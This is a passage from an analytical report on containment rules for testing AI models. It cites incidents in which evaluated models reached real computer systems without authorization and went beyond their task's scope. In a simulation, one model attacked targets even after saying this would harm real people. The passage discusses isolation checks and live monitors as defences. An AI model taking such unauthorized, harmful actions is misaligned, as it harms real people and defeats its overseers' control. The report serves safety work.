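However, a written rule could have contained the same mistake as the test. AISI had considered internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. If it had written the judgment into an LCO in 2025, the July test might have complied with it. The rule would also have needed an expiry condition, such as requiring a new decision on internet access for each new model. Carlucci and colleagues identify the same gap inside AI companies, where a new model can arrive overnight while monitoring is still set up for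 the old one.

The agents had no specific instruction to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. Such an instruction might have helped, but would have been a weak safeguard on its own. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. A blocked network connection works whatever the model concludes. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. In *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026), the Australian government warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

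Three other incidents, disclosed by Anthropic on July 30, show why an LCO needs a test as well as a condition. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations in another organization's environment. The models were supposed to have no internet connection, and were told they had none, but someone had misconfigured the environment. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on this single layer of defense. Checking the connection before each evaluation could have revealed the fault.

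By the end of August, Anthropic had asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices that contain most of the parts of an LCO:

- **Condition.** By default, the test environment has no outside connection except to the model itself.
- **Tests.** Before each evaluation, the tester verifies the isolation, has the model try to break out under close supervision, and confirms that the task can be solved.
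- **Required action.** A live monitor alerts a person and ends the run if the model goes outside the stated scope.

The check that a task can be solved addresses one likely cause of the July incident. In some runs, an error in AISI's instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended task to succeed.

The practices allow internet access for some tests if Anthropic and the tester can "reliably detect and halt" runs in which the model exceeds its scope. "Reliably" could be defined as a miss rate below 1%, though the choice of 1% would again be a judgment. As with the misuse filter, catching all of about 300 staged violations would support that rate, if they resembled what a real model might try.

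AISI also based its decision to resume work on the state of its safeguards. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on October 1 that AISI had made these changes, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most testing. Earlier in the year, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set "strict exit criteria" that teams had to meet before returning to their old jobs. Both approaches are closer to reactor practice than a fixed-length pause would be.

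So far, these conditions bind only the organizations that accept them. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help develop shared practices and technical standards, and is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Without an outside check, a company can also overrule its own tests. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, so training in those environments continued for longer than it should have.
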